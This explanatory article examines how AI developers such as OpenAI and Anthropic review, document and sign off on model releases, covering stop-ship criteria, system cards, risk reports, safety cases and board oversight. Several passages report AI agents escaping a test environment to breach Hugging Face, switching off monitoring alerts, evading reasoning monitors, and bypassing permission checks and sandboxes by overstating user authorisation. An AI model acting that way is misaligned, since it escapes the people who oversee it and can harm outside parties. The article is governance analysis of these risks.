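# Binding risk sign-off before release at AI developers

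## How a trained model becomes a release

Before an AI developer releases a new model, it normally holds a release review, which examines the model's risks and safeguards and ends in a decision to release the model, restrict it, delay it or refuse it. Someone at the company then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) mostly run these reviews themselves, under their own policies, so the company that might have to refuse a release is also the one that would earn money from it. A review is binding if the people who want the release cannot override a refusal easily, secretly or on their own.

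An invented case shows what such a review has to settle. A developer has finished training a model and has told customers to expect it on the 15th of the month. On the 6th, a tester finds that users can get around the model's refusals and get working help with breaking into company networks. The developer has a filter that stops nine in ten of these attempts. Retraining would probably fix the problem but would take six weeks. Someone now has to decide whether and how to release the model on the 15th.

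In August 2026, OpenAI's upcoming model Astra did well enough in tests that the company could not rule out the "critical" level of cybersecurity ability under its own safety policy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before deployment. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet the critical level and needed stronger safeguards. Because the first warning came while Astra was still inside the company, OpenAI had more options than it would have had a month after launch.

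### From training to general release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 policy statement, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. External deployment often starts with a period of limited access, followed by general release. At each step, more people can use the model and the developer's decision becomes harder to reverse.

During training, the developer holds the only copies of the model. It can stop the run, go back to an earlier saved version, retrain, or throw the model away, though it loses computing time and is delayed. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reported that OpenAI says it can cut off further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop command. OpenAI built that control into the systems that run its models, so that research teams need not each build their own. According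 to the same report, OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September 2026, which OpenAI had not intended. Neither kind of stop reverses anything a model has already done on someone else's computers.

Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff and systems use the model, before a public release or without one. People outside the company may not notice this step, but it considerably widens the model's reach. OpenAI's employees can give a model access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, and IT之家 reports that OpenAI considers the risk higher at this stage and relies more on live monitoring. The developer can still withdraw the model without breaking a promise to any customer, and can still shelve the public launch. But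 withdrawal doesn't bring back files the model has sent outside the company, and code it wrote may already be running in the company's tools. Withdrawal also depends on somebody noticing a problem. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, a disclosure that California's attorney general later cited against the company, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

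Under limited access, only a chosen group of customers or outside testers can use the model. The developer knows who they are, can log what they do, and can cut off any of them. It can also call off the general release, with some embarrassment, but it cannot retrieve the answers the model has already given these users.

General release takes two forms. Usually the developer keeps the model on its own machines and sells access through a website or a programming interface. It can then tighten a filter overnight, remove a function, or withdraw the model. Withdrawal gets harder every week, because customers build products that break without the model. Other developers publish the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produced. Anyone can download that file, copy it and strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In the invented case, retraining after the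 launch is a remedy if the developer hosts the model, though it comes six weeks late. If the developer has published the weights, the faulty version stays in circulation alongside the repaired one.

### The terms of the decision

The *risk* in the invented case is that someone uses the model to break into a network, weighed by how likely that is and how much damage would follow. A *mitigation* is anything that lowers the risk, such as the filter, retraining, account monitoring, or an access list of vetted customers. *Residual risk* is what remains after counting the mitigations actually in place. On the 15th only the filter is in place and retraining is still just planned, so the residual risk is whatever gets through the filter.

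That residual risk looks larger when reviewers count users who get through after several attempts rather than single attempts. The filter blocks 90 per cent of attempts, but a user can try again. If every attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A filter that blocks one wording may block the next five as well, and a user who fails may learn from it. Still, the same filter could be described as blocking 90 per cent of attempts or as letting a patient user through about two times in three, and reviewers' decisions would probably depend on which description they read.

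*Risk acceptance*, or sign-off, is the decision by a named person or body that the residual risk is tolerable and the release may proceed. If the head of product signs off on the understanding that the retrained version will follow the next month, the retraining becomes a *deferred mitigation*, a fix for a known problem that the developer promises to make after release.

Now suppose that in the spring, before anyone knew how this model would test, the company had written down that no model ships while more than one in a hundred such attempts succeeds. That rule is a *stop-ship criterion*, a condition set in advance that bars release until the developer corrects it. The filter misses the limit by a factor of ten, so the launch has to wait. If the company launches on the 15th anyway, it has granted a *waiver*, a decision to release although a stop-ship criterion is met. Without the rule, the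 same launch would have been an ordinary risk acceptance, and nobody would have had to admit to an exception. A criterion therefore has some effect even where the company is free to waive it, because somebody has to sign the waiver.

### Recording, advising and blocking

How the tester's finding affects the launch depends on the powers the company has given its reviewers. The weakest is the power to record a concern, which leaves the launch to go ahead unless someone with more authority reads the record and acts. A warning can achieve little if no one heeds it, as OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, described below, shows. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing that report, says the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

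Some reviewers can only advise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of leaders from several parts of the company. When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it explained that the group reads the reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the framework, the leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. An adviser's objection carries weight and may be uncomfortable to overrule, but the launch can still go ahead.

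A reviewer with the power to block a release can keep it from proceeding for as long as the objection stands. OpenAI has adopted something close to this for work in progress, if not for launches. When its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to safety, security and research teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Work therefore stops if doubt remains, and whoever wants to continue has to produce the evidence. Under an advisory arrangement, a release can easily go ahead despite doubt, because a worried reviewer has to persuade an executive who already has a release date planned.

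A company can truthfully announce that its safety staff reviewed a release no matter which of these powers they held, so outsiders can infer very little about the staff's authority from the word "reviewed."

### How the stop-ship idea reached AI

Stop-ship criteria come from ordinary software and product release practice. Before a launch, a team agrees which defects are serious enough to delay it, such as a fault that destroys customers' data, and which can be fixed in a later update. The team does this early because people judge a defect more leniently when the launch is a week away.

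In 2023 AI developers began publishing what are now called safety frameworks, which are policies on severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept that year, and the first company policy followed in September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards.

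Eleven of the twelve policies also include conditions for halting deployment or development. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Magic and NVIDIA had conditions only for development, and Cohere had neither. Each count was one higher than in METR's March 2025 edition, nine months earlier. The counts include any stated condition, even one that leaves every judgement to the company's own executives. METR also noted that there was no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk is. Software teams can usually agree that losing data is unacceptable, but AI developers are setting limits for harms that have mostly not happened yet, without an agreed scale.

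OpenAI's first framework had a rule that resembled a classic stop-ship criterion. The company scored each model's risk after mitigations and could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below. It replaced the rule in April 2025. Fortune (2025) described the change as a move from releasing nothing above medium risk to considering "high risk" models if the company had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The two versions differ less than that suggests, because the old score already took mitigations into account, and a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could pass under either. But OpenAI dropped the fixed score, and its leaders now have to judge whether they have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. Although the score also came from a judgement, people who want to ship a model can argue with a judgement more easily than with a number.

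### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) left the isolated environment where the company was testing their cybersecurity skills and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that most of the activity came from an internal research model OpenAI had never intended to release. California sued the company on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) says the complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during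 testing. No court has ruled on the case yet. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", and its spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In the weeks after the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and held back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It also isolated its research environments more strictly and extended its monitoring, which Help Net Security reports adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, though the company said the breach was not the only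 reason for the changes.

A review that starts when a launch date approaches would never have examined that research model, which had no launch date. OpenAI has since moved the question to an earlier stage. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

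## What developers write down about unresolved risks

Developers already write several kinds of documents about the risks of their models, and OpenAI's proposal for safety documentation during training would add to these. Some go to the public, and others go to release reviewers or a regulator. How much a reader can learn about an unresolved risk depends a good deal on the document.

### System cards

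A system card is the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It has more than 200 pages and covers severe risks (such as biological weapons), cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, the model's behaviour when using software tools, alignment (roughly, whether the model acts as its developer intends), the model's possible welfare, and its general abilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic said it was somewhat uncertain about this judgement.

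Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Fable 5.1 is on general sale with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The distinction matters when reading the card for residual risk, because a Mythos 5.1 result mostly shows what the model can do, while a Fable 5.1 result shows what an ordinary customer can get from it. In each section, Anthropic says which version it tested.

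A single figure in a launch document can also measure less of a model's risk than it seems to. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. So 8.5 per cent got past Astra's own refusals. But OpenAI also screens the model's inputs and outputs with separate programs called classifiers, and it looks for abuse afterwards. The residual risk is whatever gets past all of these together, which nobody can work out from the 8.5 per cent.

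Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers have adopted system cards and similar documents unevenly, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A risk that a developer has not listed will also be missing from its record of unresolved risks.

### The reports OpenAI's reviewers read

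Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI prepares two reports for its Safety Advisory Group. One of them, the Capabilities Report, gives the results of automated tests in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for these tests in advance, a score which suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The group considers the scores but makes its own judgement. It can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which means slower work such as testing by human experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users keep finding better ways to draw them out after release.

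The Safeguards Report covers the protections meant to keep a dangerous ability from causing harm. OpenAI's staff list the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm and match each one to safeguards. They then describe how well those safeguards work, assess the residual risk, and note any limits of the information. For each safeguard, they also choose a way to measure it and a level it has to reach. After Astra reached the critical level, for example, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, encryption of saved versions of the model and monitoring of its tool use, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Each of these safeguards would need its own measure and passing level.

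OpenAI writes the Safeguards Report before launch, so the report describes planned safeguards. Its estimate of residual risk is right only if all of them are working on release day. In the invented case from the previous section, a report that included the retraining would count it six weeks before it took effect.

OpenAI promises the public less information than the reviewers get. It commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each category, its reasons for deploying and, for models above its "high" threshold, information about safeguards. It may shorten or redact any of this. It does not commit to publishing the assessment of residual risk, though it could include this among its reasons for deploying. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations.

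### Anthropic's Risk Reports

A system card comes out once, with its model, but risks change between launches. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, took effect on 24 February 2026 and introduced a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic offers publicly and any internal models it determines could pose significant extra risk, which always include those it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. For an internal model, the discussion is due within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that the model falls within the report's scope.

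For each threat model (a specific way in which an AI model could cause a catastrophe), Anthropic has to describe the evidence, the mitigations and their effectiveness, and the remaining risk. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. It also has to describe where its practice departed from the previous report and whether decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable. This review is probably the most useful part for tracking an unresolved risk, because Anthropic has to report whether it did what it had described.

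The August 2026 report shows why the look-back matters. It ran to 186 pages and revealed that Anthropic had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A security blog's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights two ratings that got worse. Anthropic raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The earlier rating had apparently counted a safeguard that was partly missing, so Anthropic's reviewers could have read the previous report carefully and still accepted more risk than they thought.

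Readers outside the company see a redacted version. Anthropic may remove material to comply with the law, to protect intellectual property or personal privacy, or to keep dangerous information from spreading, and its policy also allows other grounds. In August, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether part of the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model found the section largely faithful. But it criticised Anthropic for fully redacting an incident that it rated among the most informative about alignment, when the company could have published an abstract version. Anthropic published the criticism and kept the redaction. A Claude model reviewing a report on Claude models is hardly independent,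 as the model acknowledged in its review, but the public can at least learn from the criticism that something important is missing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much the company had voluntarily disclosed, presuming that it was not silently leaving out the worst, which readers of the public version cannot check.

### The model report for the EU

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, calls for a Safety and Security Model Report. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI uses this report to record the results of its risk assessment and the measures it took. The same report serves as its "transparency report" under California's frontier AI law. OpenAI also writes down why it considers the risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which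 that justification might stop holding. In the invented case, the justification might no longer hold, and the company would have to reconsider it, if more than one attempt in ten began to get past the filter or if the company connected the model to tools for scanning networks.

The EU report also covers smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework. In the framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For the EU and California, OpenAI includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves to other policies. A finding can therefore be a reportable risk in the EU report but fall below the framework's threshold.

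OpenAI updates the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training, wider use or a serious incident, has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risk. For its most capable models, it also considers an update every six months. It can skip that update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month.

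### What a usable entry contains

OpenAI and Anthropic describe these documents as mostly test results and arguments about those results. Engineers in older safety-critical industries also keep a hazard log, a running list of the hazards they still have to deal with. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a hazard log may link to a tracking system that assigns actions for every hazard the organisation considers unacceptable. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

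For a release review, an entry in such a log needs to cover the present state of the problem and what will happen to it after launch. If the developer in the invented case launched on the 15th with the filter alone, a complete entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Users can get around the model's refusals and obtain working help with breaking into company networks |
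| Evidence | The tester's prompts and success rates, from the version due for release |
| Severity and likelihood | Serious damage to each company attacked; about a 65 per cent chance that a user succeeds within ten attempts, if attempts are independent |
| Mitigation in place | A filter that stops nine in ten attempts |
| What remains | One attempt in ten, and more for users who learn from failure |
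| Owner | The head of safeguards, by name |
| Due date | Retrained version in service by the 18th of the following month |
| If the date is missed | The company switches off the model's coding tools until the retrained version is ready |

The evidence has to come from the version that will ship, because later training can change how a model behaves. The owner should be one person, not a team, because a team can lose interest in a problem without anyone deciding to. The last line has to set a consequence the company would notice if it misses the 18th, since otherwise the date is only an estimate.

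### Three findings from 2026

GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning as it works, and OpenAI runs automated monitors that check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In the model's system card, OpenAI reported that Astra-class models could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade them. The company saw no sign that the model was hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI wrote that it takes the trend seriously and is still investigating. Because the company relies on live monitoring to catch many kinds of problems in models its own staff use, any weakness in the monitoring that it had not accounted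 for would also weaken its other assessments that depend on it.

When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, the model launched subagents (further AI agents that take on part of a job) with permission checks switched off. Anthropic put these cases at fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, with no goal of its own. The risk in any single task is low, but 0.01 per cent of a million completions is 100 cases, so a reviewer would also want to know how heavily staff use the model and what it could reach when the checks were off.

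The third finding concerns influence campaigns. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards on its ability to run them, and the score fell within the range for the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appears to be saturated (models score so high that it no longer separates them) and uses simulated targets instead of people. Both reasons are fair, but they are also reasons to run a better test, and the card's summary does not describe one. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes a more cautious practice of treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. But its tests for manipulation are still at an early stage, so it has not really shown that it would do the same for manipulation.

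The table below compares the three findings with the fields of a complete entry. It uses what each developer wrote next to the finding, which is in the card's executive summary for Mythos 5.1 and in the discussion of monitoring for Astra. Anthropic discusses its findings in more detail later in the card, but someone deciding on a launch needs these details in one place.

| Field | Astra: evading monitors | Mythos 5.1: bypassing permission checks | Mythos 5.1: influence campaigns |
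|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Present | Present | Present |
| Evidence | Present, with its limits | Present, from internal monitoring | Present, but inconclusive |
| Severity and likelihood | Partly: conditions described | Partly: rate given, no severity rating | Missing |
| Mitigation in place | Partly: monitoring continues, in weakened form | Partly: monitoring catches cases | Missing |
| What remains | Partly: mainly tasks needing less reasoning | Partly: a rate without a volume | Missing |
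| Owner | The company as a whole | Missing | Missing |
| Due date | "Continuing to investigate" | Missing | Missing |
| If the date is missed | No date to miss | No date to miss | No date to miss |

The developers were fairly open about what they had found and how, but they said much less about what would happen next. Anthropic came closer to a proper entry in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. A small table in the report summarises the case, listing the model, its uses, the mitigations in place and the overall risk, "very low but not negligible". In a row about the future, Anthropic wrote that it hopes to improve its assessments and mitigations over time.

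Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, has a firmer statement of the same kind. Anthropic assessed the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. It wrote that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low, and that it saw an achievable way to make significant improvements. But a reviewer six months later could not use that statement to decide whether the company was late. Anthropic separately publishes goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and promises to grade its progress in public, but its policy expressly describes them as public goals, not hard commitments.

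Companies may well keep names and dates in internal trackers. They have good reason not to publish an engineer's name, but they could still publish a job title and a deadline.

### Disclosure without acceptance

A developer can describe a problem fully without stating that anyone has accepted it. During outside testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment it was meant to stay in, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and gave transparency as its reason for reporting it. Its summary does not record an acceptance, which would have to include who decided that customers could run the model despite this behaviour, and on what grounds. Anthropic may have had excellent grounds, such as a repaired sandbox, but readers who disagree with the decision need to know them before they can argue against it.

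Readers can easily mistake a comparison with an older model for a statement that the developer has accepted the remaining risk. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI described the model as significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios than GPT-5.6 Sol. That may well be true, but a model can respond more safely than its predecessor and still be too dangerous to release, especially if it is much more capable and its remaining failures do more damage.

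Comparisons also go out of date when the older model's rating changes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties, so the same rating seemed to fit. Three weeks later, the August Risk Report raised the rating to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made Anthropic less certain about its models' behaviour. This changed part of the reason for accepting Opus 5, although the model itself was the same. Anthropic used the new rating in its September card. A company that accepts risks by comparison has to review every model it accepted on the basis of the old rating.

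Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to explain why the benefits justify the risks, and OpenAI's policy requires the company to document why it considers a risk acceptable. But these explanations mostly cover whole categories of risk, such as misalignment or cyber offence. When a specific problem turns up, like the subagents with their checks off, it is hard to tell whether someone reviewed and accepted it or whether it was just covered by an overall rating of "low". The difference matters most if the problem later causes harm, because in the second case nobody made a decision about it.

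### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to close this gap between evidence and decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The writer breaks a top-level claim into smaller claims until each one rests on something a reader can check. In a worked example by Feakins and colleagues, the top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The next level lists two hazardous events: the model helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, or it hides bad intentions from its developers. The level below lists the controls for each event during development, at deployment and afterwards, and the level below that gives the test results and studies that support those controls.

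The method would quickly expose the weak point in the invented case. Suppose the company claims that its release will not noticeably increase network break-ins, and supports this with the smaller claim that attackers cannot get useful help. The evidence is a filter that stops nine attempts in ten. Once someone writes down that the second claim follows from this evidence, a reviewer can object that attackers will try more than once. In a long report, the same figure could appear in a table on page 140 without ever being connected to the claim it was supposed to support.

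British authorities formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries adopted them later. The researchers who brought them to AI, including Joshua Clymer, Marie Buhl and their colleagues, relied on that record to justify the idea, as Feakins and colleagues point out. Another argument for safety cases is practical, since nobody knows exactly which safeguards the next generation of models will need and a fixed checklist may include the wrong ones. Anthropic gave this reason when it stopped listing specific controls for future models and asked for a strong argument instead. It acknowledged the drawback that one developer's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's.

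A written argument also lets outsiders challenge the reasoning behind a risk rating. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on sabotage as a series of numbered claims. METR reviewed a different part of the report, on the danger that AI automates research and development, with access to some unpublished material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. In a 2025 pilot, an internal team and METR had both agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it. Neither objection would have been possible if Anthropic had published only a rating. METR's criticism of the 2026 report means that readers should not rely on that report to conclude that the risk was low, but it does not show that the risk was high, because a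 bad argument can still end in a correct rating.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, accept the idea of safety cases but think AI researchers have adopted the name without much of the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases tend to start too late, when the model is finished. These cases then tend to argue that the model is safe because nobody found anything wrong in testing. In aviation, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up until the aircraft leaves service. An aircraft is safe to fly because of the decisions they made along the way, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. The York researchers think that if AI developers drop the methods that worked in other industries, they can no longer cite those industries' success to justify using safety cases.

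They also find faults in how AI researchers build the arguments. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to explain why the evidence is enough. Some definitions count only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, so it is unclear when a known fault becomes a hazard that someone must deal with. A safety case that merely confirms what the company already wanted to do becomes "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom they cite, worries that safety cases harm people's thinking and says developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

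The criticised researchers had partly anticipated the point about timing. Clymer and colleagues deliberately covered only deployment decisions, but noted that developers could adapt the framework to training decisions. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, discussed steps during development and proposed a separate safety case for the first stage of training. The York researchers reply that this remains underdeveloped, and that splitting the case by stage hides how decisions at one stage affect the next. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal on training runs also partly meets the York researchers' demands.

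AI researchers can also say in their defence that a developer has to train a model and then find out what it can do, whereas an aircraft engineer can calculate how a wing will behave from its shape. Safety arguments for AI therefore have to rely more on testing. Feakins and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that many quantitative methods from safety engineering would be hard to apply to frontier AI. But the Hugging Face incident supports their main complaint, since a safety case that began at deployment would have missed the research model behind most of the incident.

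The York researchers' standard for accepting a risk is harder to carry over. British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a risk owner may stop reducing a risk once the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Feakins and colleagues propose using this standard even for a tiny chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, where the possible harm looks infinite. It is not clear that this helps, because if the harm really is that large, hardly any cost is disproportionate and the owner could never stop. In practice someone at the company would have to decide how much weight to give a small chance of an enormous loss, and could then record that decision in the safety case.

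## Who accepts the remaining risk, and who can refuse

At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates accepts the residual risk of a release. The appendix on decision-making in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework gives him that responsibility and the final decision on whether to release a model. Few developers are this explicit. Company policies usually describe the evidence collected before a release, but often omit who weighs it and whether anyone can stop the release. OpenAI's arrangements may change, since the company has been rewriting its framework since August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

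### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

Technical staff prepare the evidence. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the job included testing models for dangerous abilities, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed more safeguards or a restricted release. OpenAI has since dissolved the preparedness team and spread this work across other groups, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Goryachev (2026).

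The Safety Advisory Group reads the resulting reports and can respond in three ways. If it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, it recommends deployment. If it is unsure, it can ask for more tests of the safeguards. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend stronger ones or different release conditions. Rejecting the release outright is not one of the options, and OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. In the invented case from the first section, the group would probably suggest launching on the 15th to vetted customers only, rather than calling off the launch. That may well be the right advice, but these rules mean the group starts by assuming that some version of the release will go ahead.

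The group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. A model outside the framework doesn't go through the framework's review. The group only advises on whether to release a model. Leadership appoints the group's members and, under the appendix, can also decide without waiting for the group's advice.

Altman's right to designate someone else makes it harder to know who actually decides. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that OpenAI employees told The New York Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. This account concerns security rather than releases, so it doesn't show that Altman has delegated release sign-off, but it does show that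 the person with formal authority may know less about a problem than the people running things from day to day.

Under its separate framework for European and Californian law, OpenAI also will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further mitigations sufficiently reduce that risk. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved", but OpenAI does not name the approver there and refers readers to the same appendix. For the EU, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that legally provides the models there, oversees these risks. OpenAI doesn't say whether that board could keep a model out of Europe after the parent company had approved it.

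### What OpenAI's board can do

OpenAI's board has had some power over releases since the first Preparedness Framework. In December 2023, Altman and his leadership team could decide to release a system, but the board could reverse the decision, according to The Edge Singapore. In May 2024, the board set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee without him, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with the power to delay launches over safety concerns. The Verge, which reported the change, wrote that company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI also promised the full board periodic briefings on safety and security.

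In October 2025, the committee's power, until then an internal rule, became part of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. In return, they let OpenAI restructure its for-profit business, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Under the commitments, the committee belongs to the foundation and reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require mitigations, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

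Under that last provision, the committee can stop a release because it finds the risk too high, without having to show that OpenAI broke its framework or scored a model wrongly. OpenAI also agreed that its directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, argues that the commitments cover not only launches but also how OpenAI tests an unreleased model, whether and how it supervises that model, and how quickly it resumes work after an incident. It calls safety and security the one narrow area in which full nonprofit control survived the restructuring, and concludes that the nonprofit must answer for the Hugging Face incident. The group has an interest in reading the agreements broadly, but the committee's remit includes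 development as well as release, so the testing behind the incident does seem to fall within it.

The committee's main weakness is that OpenAI doesn't need its sign-off to release a model. Altman can accept the residual risk on his own authority, and the release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. The committee also relies largely on leadership's briefings to know when it might need to intervene. If leadership gave it only the more flattering description of the filter in the invented case, it might never consider doing so.

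People also disagree about how independent the directors are. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, wrote that OpenAI's board "has been filled with Altman's allies." When the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Kolter did not, though he could attend as an observer. Directors who serve on both boards hear more about the business, which helps oversight, but they are also responsible for its results.

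### A veto over training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that give individual employees the power to refuse. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

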